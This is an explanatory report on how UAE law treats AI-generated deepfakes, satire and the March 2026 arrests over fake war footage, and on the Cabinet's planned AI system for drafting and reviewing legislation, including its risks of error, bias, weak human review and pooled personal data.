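### A cloned voice and a cartoon

A fraudster clones a minister's voice and adds it to real footage so that the minister appears to promise guaranteed returns on an investment. An illustrator uses AI to make a picture of the same minister asleep on a heap of unanswered complaints and posts it, labelled as satire.

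Once somebody pays because of the video, the fraudster can be punished under Article 40 of the cybercrime law. It punishes online fraud, including fraud by impersonation, with at least a year in prison, a fine of AED 250,000 to 1 million, or both. If the fraudster posted the video from a fake account in the ministry's name, Article 11 adds a prison term of up to five years and a fine of AED 200,000 to 2 million. The false-news offence would probably apply as well. Article 44 might not, because the fraudster wants money and may not intend to insult the minister. Such scams are a real problem. Gulf News, where Ata's article appeared, has also reported an official warning about deepfakes of Human Resources Ministry officials.

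The illustrator's satirical picture of the minister took nothing from anyone, and its label kept it from deceiving people, but it could still be a crime. Article 25 of the cybercrime law sets a penalty of up to five years in prison and a fine of up to AED 500,000 for publishing images with the intention of mocking the state, its institutions or its "national public figures", who very likely include ministers. The picture could also be an insult under Article 43, aggravated by the minister's office, and an offence under Article 44 if the illustrator started from a real photo. Because the illustrator did not seek official approval, the picture also breaches the content standards on the regulator's reading. The label would help against a charge of false news, but the cybercrime law has no exception for satire.

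Prosecutors might well ignore the picture, but the courts have punished parody before. Well before the 2021 law, the State Security Court convicted eight of nine defendants over a 19-minute spoof video about a district of Dubai, Gulf News reported. The court sentenced six to a year in prison, three of them in their absence, and two to eight months.

### The arrests of March 2026

The best-documented arrests over AI-made content took place during the war that followed the United States and Israel's attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran began firing on the UAE, and by 3 March the UAE's defence ministry had counted 812 drones, 186 ballistic missiles and eight cruise missiles (Binnie, *Iran conflict 2026*, 2026). On 6 March the Attorney-General, Hamad Saif Al Shamsi, warned people not to photograph or share images of places hit by projectiles or debris, because such images could cause panic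 (Aletihad, *UAE Attorney-General warns against sharing incident site images, misleading digital content*, 2026).

A week later, Al Shamsi ordered the arrest and urgent trial of ten people of various nationalities. According to Aletihad's *UAE Attorney-General orders arrest of 10 defendants for expedited trial* (2026), they had posted AI-made footage that falsely showed explosions, large fires and strikes on landmarks, along with real footage of air defences intercepting attacks. Al Shamsi cited a minimum penalty of one year in prison and a fine of AED 100,000. Those are the ordinary minimums in Article 52. They double in a crisis or emergency, which would seem to include a missile attack.

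Al Shamsi ordered 25 more arrests the next day, as Aletihad's *Attorney-General orders arrest of 25 defendants of various nationalities for expedited trial* (2026) reports. Prosecutors accused one group of making clips with AI or passing off foreign footage as local, sometimes adding national flags or dates to make them convincing. A second group had posted genuine videos of missiles and interceptions, with commentary and sound effects that prosecutors said would spread panic. The third had praised a hostile state and its leaders. No verdicts for any of the 35 appear to have been published by early December.

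The people with genuine footage could face the same charge as those who used AI, and proving that a video is authentic may be no defence. The cybercrime law's definition of false data includes material that is misleading "within the context" in which it appears, so a real video with explosions added to the soundtrack might count as false data. The official statement on the first ten went further and said that publishing such clips, "whether real or fabricated", could harm public security and reveal the country's defences.

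In a case unrelated to the war, Dubai Police used a food delivery to a public park to trace a suspect who had sent a woman AI-faked images and threats from an anonymous account (Fouda, 2026, *How Dubai Police traced an anonymous account*). If the sender was trying to force the woman to do something, Article 42 on extortion and threats would apply, which carries up to two years in prison, or up to ten in more serious cases. No verdict is known in this case either.

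### Public order and criticism of the state

The official case for these laws starts with fraud, privacy and false news, which the UAE government's web portal lists among the cybercrime law's concerns. Officials also say the danger is growing. A Dubai Police study found that deepfakes are becoming harder to detect (The National, *Dubai Police says deepfakes getting harder to detect*, 2026). Mohammed Saeed Al Shehhi, secretary-general of the National Media Authority, called disinformation an organised industry at a police conference in November 2026. *How AI helped the UAE fight fake news during recent attacks* (Ali, 2026) also reports his account of how the authorities used AI to find misleading posts about the country, with people still responsible for checking the posts and making decisions. The Authority's chairman, Abdulla Al Hamed, wants social media platforms to take responsibility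 for harm from misleading content and to stop rewarding it (Abigael, *Making fear and anger profitable fuels fake news*, 2026).

Human rights organisations see the March arrests as part of a wider suppression of information. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Criminalizing Truth* (2026) criticises "sweeping bans" across the Gulf on filming the attacks and on sharing or commenting on footage of them. Amnesty International UK's *Gulf states arrest over 1,000 and strip citizenship for online war posts* describes a crackdown on free expression by states that want to protect a "glossy image".

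The government does not appear to have answered either organisation directly. The closest thing to a reply is the Attorney-General's argument at the time that false clips frightened people under attack and real ones could help the enemy. Both points have some force, since a convincing fake of a burning landmark can send people running in the wrong direction, and many countries restrict what people may publish about air defences in wartime.

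But the laws reach well beyond such cases, and on this point the critics have the better argument. Article 52 applies in peacetime and restricts people from reporting news that contradicts the official account. Its wording could cover a resident who correctly reported a death that the authorities had denied. Article 25 protects the state's "reputation, prestige, or dignity", which any effective criticism is likely to damage. The law also classes both offences as crimes against state security, alongside hacking government systems and promoting terrorist groups.

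Prosecutors also use the false-news rules for ordinary commercial disputes. In September 2026 an Abu Dhabi federal appeals court fined seven people AED 500,000 each for spreading false information that contradicted official data and for fixing poultry prices, among other offences, according to Al Bayan's *إدانة وتغريم 7 متهمين بنشر وتداول أخبار وبيانات زائفة* (2026).

A narrower law could still cover the fake explosions and the cloned minister. It could require prosecutors to show that the defendant knew the content was false and that it was likely to cause serious harm, and it could exempt obvious satire. It would probably still make the March defendants who invented strikes on landmarks guilty, but not the illustrator.

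## Using AI to draft and review laws

The federal government wants AI to help write new laws and to keep checking existing ones. On 14 April 2025 the Cabinet approved a "regulatory intelligence ecosystem", a set of AI tools that would draw on a database of all the country's laws. It also created the Regulatory Intelligence Office to build these tools.

The Office belongs to the General Secretariat of the Cabinet, the Cabinet's administrative arm. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, it leads the design and running of the system, working with federal and local authorities and private companies. The announcement gives the Office no power to make law, but the Office is part of the Cabinet, where federal bills and regulations begin.

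### The 70 percent target

The Cabinet said the system would "accelerate the legislative process by up to 70 percent" by saving time and effort in research, drafting, evaluation and enactment. The Cabinet gave no baseline, and the government does not appear to have published one since. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how long a law takes now, or whether the government measures that time from the first idea or the first draft.

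The wording is also ambiguous. If a law takes ten months, cutting that time by 70 percent would leave three months, while making the process 70 percent faster would leave almost six. A month later, officials spoke of shortening the cycle "from months to weeks", which fits the first reading better. Because the target is "up to" 70 percent, a single quick amendment could be enough to meet it.

Drafting may not be the slow part of lawmaking. The blog essay *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea*, from Schneier on Security, argues that agreeing on a law's content takes much longer than writing it, even among a small ruling elite. The UAE's record supports this. The government changed 90 percent of its laws in four years, before it had the new system, according to Arab News' *UAE outlines approach to AI governance amid regulation debate*. An AI model could quickly draft the PDPL's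 overdue executive regulations, but the Cabinet would still need the regulator to propose them.

### One trade-licence rule, step by step

An invented example shows how the parts of the system would work together. A federal regulation requires home bakery owners to submit a stamped copy of their tenancy contract whenever they renew their trade licence. The emirates issue the licences and already keep registers of tenancy contracts.

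The system would start from a database that links federal and local laws with court rulings, government procedures and public services. A government white paper of January 2026 calls this a "unified regulatory digital twin", a constantly updated copy of all the country's rules and how they operate. Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime* explains that it would include the law of the DIFC and ADGM. In the bakery case, the database would connect the federal regulation to each emirate's licensing procedure, the tenancy registers, and judgments in which bakers had challenged fines for late renewal.

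The software would then track what the rule does in practice. It would find that a fifth of home bakers renew late, usually because they lack the stamp, and that judges often cancel their fines. By comparing the texts, it would flag the stamp as redundant, because the registers hold the same information. It would also monitor foreign legislation and find countries where the licensing office checks the tenancy electronically.

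Next, working within limits that people have set, the AI drafts an amendment that replaces the stamp with an electronic check. Before anyone issues the amendment, the AI simulates its effects and predicts fewer late renewals and less income from fines.

A lawyer in the General Secretariat reviews the draft and notices that the electronic check would reject bakers who live with relatives and have no tenancy contract in their own name. Licensing officials have always accepted a letter from the landlord instead, but nobody wrote that practice down, so it is not in the database. The lawyer adds an exception for these bakers.

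The amendment then needs the same approval as any other. Because the rule is in executive regulations, the Cabinet can change it without consulting the FNC. A change to a law would need a bill or a decree-law.

Once the new rule is in force, the system measures late renewals against a target. In one emirate, the check rejects valid tenancies because the register is out of date. Officials could respond with what the white paper calls "targeted guidance" or "local adjustments".

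The plan also covers enforcement. UAE Legislation's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025), a notice on the government's legislation portal, lists "immediately enforcing" rules through direct links to government databases. For example, licensing software could reject a baker's application on the day a rule changes, before any official has looked at it. An error in the rule would then affect people much sooner.

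### Still in development

The General Secretariat presented the plan to more than 120 leaders from federal and local bodies at a session in May 2025, according to the notice. The white paper followed at the World Economic Forum in Davos. In November 2026 Maryam Al Hammadi, the minister of state who heads the General Secretariat, gave a progress report in a speech during Dubai Future Week.

Al Hammadi said the government was still developing the system and hoped to open it in 2027 to federal and local bodies, legislators and legal specialists, Al Bayan reported on 20 November. The system would use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to propose drafts for specialists to review. The target was still up to 70 percent.

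No law or regulation is publicly known to have been drafted with the system. Al Hammadi mentioned that a Cabinet decision on driverless vehicles was being prepared, but linked it to the government's "legislation lab", which tests new technologies that existing rules block or do not cover.

UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026) names the two companies known to be involved: Presight, a data analytics company in the Abu Dhabi group G42, and the consultancy PwC. Both helped write the white paper. PwC's Middle East senior partner, Hani Ashkar, said the firm was also using its generative AI capabilities "at national scale" to help design the system. The launch announcement does not name an AI model. In 2025, experts thought the government would probably have to combine several models or systems, according to Opanasenko's *The United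 Arab Emirates wants to be the first in the world*.

Two newer projects are separate from this lawmaking system. The Cabinet AI Adviser, approved on 2 September 2026, gives ministers 32 AI assistants that analyse policies and legislation and recommend decisions (Al Amir, 2026, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*). FedAI, which the government announced in late November 2026, is a shared platform on which federal bodies can build and run many kinds of AI systems. Wamda's *Arabic.AI joins UAE government's FedAI ecosystem as founding partner* (2026) lists Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud among FedAI's first 17 partners, but that does not make them suppliers of the lawmaking system.

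### Is it a world first?

The Cabinet called its system "the first of its kind globally", but Schneier on Security points to earlier cases. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance on replacing water meters. Ramiro Rosário, a council member, had used ChatGPT to write it and did not disclose this before the vote. France's government has trained its own model to assist with legislative tasks.

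The US state of Ohio is a closer precedent for the UAE's plan to review existing laws. It began using AI to revise its administrative code in 2020. Jon Husted, then lieutenant governor, claims the project eliminated 2.2 million words of unnecessary regulation.

Khoury (2025), in *The UAE'S Legal System Enters A New Era*, argues more narrowly, and more defensibly, that no other country has put AI across the entire legislative process under a single national body. *It's happening, UAE edition* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) quotes an April 2025 Financial Times article in which AI researchers said the plan went further than anything elsewhere, although details were scant. These claims may well be true of the plan's design, but Porto Alegre has passed a law written by AI, and the UAE is not publicly known to have done so.

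### Errors and bias in the drafts

Vincent Straub, a researcher at Oxford, told the Financial Times that AI models still "hallucinate", or make things up, and have "reliability issues" (PYMNTS's *UAE Eyes Future of Governance with AI as Co-Legislator* (2025) summarises the interview). According to AI News, computer scientist Marina De Vos warned that AI might produce legislation that "makes sense to a machine" but not to society.

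Straub's objection has weakened since then. Models are much stronger, and a system built on a complete legal database can catch invented citations fairly easily, because software can look up every article and ruling a draft cites and reject any it cannot find.

De Vos's objection is harder to answer. Even if every citation in the bakery amendment were correct, the draft would still have shut down bakers who live with relatives. A better model might flag the need to check for them, but it could not retrieve information that officials never recorded in the database.

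Schneier on Security replies that people make mistakes in laws too. A typo in a 900-page law nearly brought down US health care reforms in 2015, before the Supreme Court excused it. Similarly, the English and Arabic versions of the UAE's PDPL differ on automated decisions, and the law's articles on transfers abroad leave a gap. Software that compares texts would probably have found both problems. The case for using AI to check laws is stronger than the case for letting it write them, because a false alarm wastes an hour of a lawyer's time, while a bad rule can put people out of business.

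The UAE government does not appear to have published any test results for its system, so its error rate is unknown. Ohio's count of deleted words does not help, because it does not show how many of them the state should have kept. A fair test would be to give the system the instructions behind some existing laws and have experienced lawyers mark its drafts and the human ones without knowing which were which. The General Secretariat could publish the results before it opens the system to others in 2027.

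The Decoder warns that flawed data could also lead to discriminatory proposals. If inspectors visit bakeries in poorer districts more often, for example, the records will show more violations there, and the system may propose stricter rules for those districts. A more capable model could correct for this only if it had records of how often inspectors visited each district.

It may also be hard to tell why the system selected one draft over another. The government can reply that a law's text is public and people can judge it on its merits. The white paper also lists transparency among its principles. Al Ahdal (2025), a lawyer who supports the project, goes further in *Smart Legislation with Human Oversight* and recommends regular audits of the models and data for bias, with independent oversight and a solid record of approvals. Al Ahdal sees these as conditions for the project's success. It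 is unclear whether anyone outside the government would see the approval records.

Even reading the text may not be enough. Schneier on Security expects AI to make laws more complex, with separate provisions for dozens or even thousands of special cases. Some could be loopholes that human readers would miss, which the political scientist Amy McKay calls "microlegislation". Better models would be better at both writing and finding such loopholes, but their ability to find them would only help people who could run the models on a draft before it became law.

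### Who reviews the drafts, and who answers for them

Officials answer many of these objections by pointing to human review. In May 2025 the General Secretariat said that human legislators would approve and issue all regulations and that AI was "a supporting tool". The white paper's framework, "Sovereign Governance-in-the-Loop", keeps people in charge at every critical point. Marie Chowdhry, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, thinks this implies audit trails, kill switches and clear limits on who may approve what.

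The safeguard works only if reviewers read carefully. A lawyer who has found nothing wrong in forty drafts will probably read the next one faster, and could easily overlook the missing exception for bakers without a tenancy contract. Better models could make this problem worse, because people find it hard to stay alert for rare errors. The speed target adds to the pressure, because evaluation is one of the stages the Cabinet wants to shorten. The white paper puts "legislative coherence and clarity" ahead of "faster law", but it was not written under a deadline.

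The General Secretariat could check how well its reviewers are doing by recording how many drafts they change or reject, and by occasionally giving them a draft with a deliberate mistake.

Even careful reviewers would answer to the Cabinet, not to voters. Rony Medaglia, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, told the Financial Times that the UAE's underlying ambition was to turn AI into "some sort of co-legislator". The FNC cannot block an AI-written draft, whereas in most parliaments the draft would still have to win a vote. Schneier on Security therefore describes the concentration of power as the main danger, because AI would give the country's hereditary rulers new tools to enact and enforce the policies they prefer.

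Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute argues in Digital Watch's *AI to draft and amend UAE laws* that a centralised government can adapt to new technology faster than more fragmented democracies. That is probably true, and it explains why the UAE can build the system quickly, but it does not address the worry about who controls it.

Al Hammadi replied more directly at Davos, saying that AI may inform decisions but "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human", as the UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026) records. Al Tunaiji, the columnist who called for clear rules on AI liability, likewise wrote in Al Bayan that AI tools for lawmaking must respect constitutional powers. Keeping responsibility with humans means officials cannot blame the software for a bad law, but it gives the people who live under that law no new way to hold those officials to account.

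Al Hammadi's November speech contained a better standard, though for an AI agent that processes and issues trade licences. Al Hammadi said that the applicant must be able to find out who is responsible and to challenge a wrong or biased decision. If the government applied this standard to lawmaking, it would name the official who approved each AI-assisted draft and let the public object before the Cabinet adopted it.

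Parts of the plan could help with this. The system would take in public opinion, and Schneier on Security describes the promised "interactive platforms" for comments on legislation as the most intriguing part for residents. FNC members could also test a bill's likely effects themselves instead of relying on the Cabinet's account, if they are among the "legislators" who receive access in 2027. Better models would make such tools more useful, but the Cabinet would still decide who may use them and whether to listen to the people who do.

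### Pooled government data

The system would also need a great deal of information about people. To see how the stamp affects home bakers, for example, it would have to link their licences, tenancies and court cases. The General Secretariat said in May 2025 that the system would comply with the UAE's data protection laws. That offers little protection at federal level, because the PDPL excludes government data and the government bodies that process it. Al Ahdal recommends aligning federal and free-zone data rules and strengthening cybersecurity for sensitive material. Both are sensible, but neither would limit how one federal body may use another's records unless the aligned rules also covered the government.

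Much of the research could use totals instead of names. For example, officials can learn that a fifth of home bakers renew late without knowing which ones. Automatic enforcement needs individual records, because software cannot reject a particular baker's application without them.

The suppliers, Presight and PwC, could benefit from seeing unpublished drafts or the data behind them. According to The Decoder, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a member of Abu Dhabi's ruling family, leads Presight's parent group, G42. PwC sells tax and legal services to companies in the region. The government does not appear to have said publicly what either firm may see.

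Better models would increase the risk to privacy, since they could infer more about people from the same records. The Cabinet could reduce this risk now, without waiting for the PDPL's regulations, by deciding which records the Regulatory Intelligence Office may link, how long it may keep them and which of them its suppliers may open.
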